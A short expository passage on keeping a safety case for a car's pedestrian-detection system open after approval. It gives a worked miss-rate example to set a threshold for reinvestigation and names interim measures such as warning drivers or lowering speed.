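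An approval can also remain legally valid after the argument behind it has failed, for example because electric scooters have become common. The safety case should therefore list the observations that would reopen it. With 300,000 encounters a year, a fleet that just meets its target misses about 30 pedestrians, and it would miss 40 or more in fewer than one year in 20. Forty confirmed misses in a year would be strong grounds for a new investigation. Since the carmaker hears of only some misses, it should set the threshold well below 40. It should also agree beforehand on what the cars will do during the investigation, such as warning drivers or lowering the speed at which they rely on the system.
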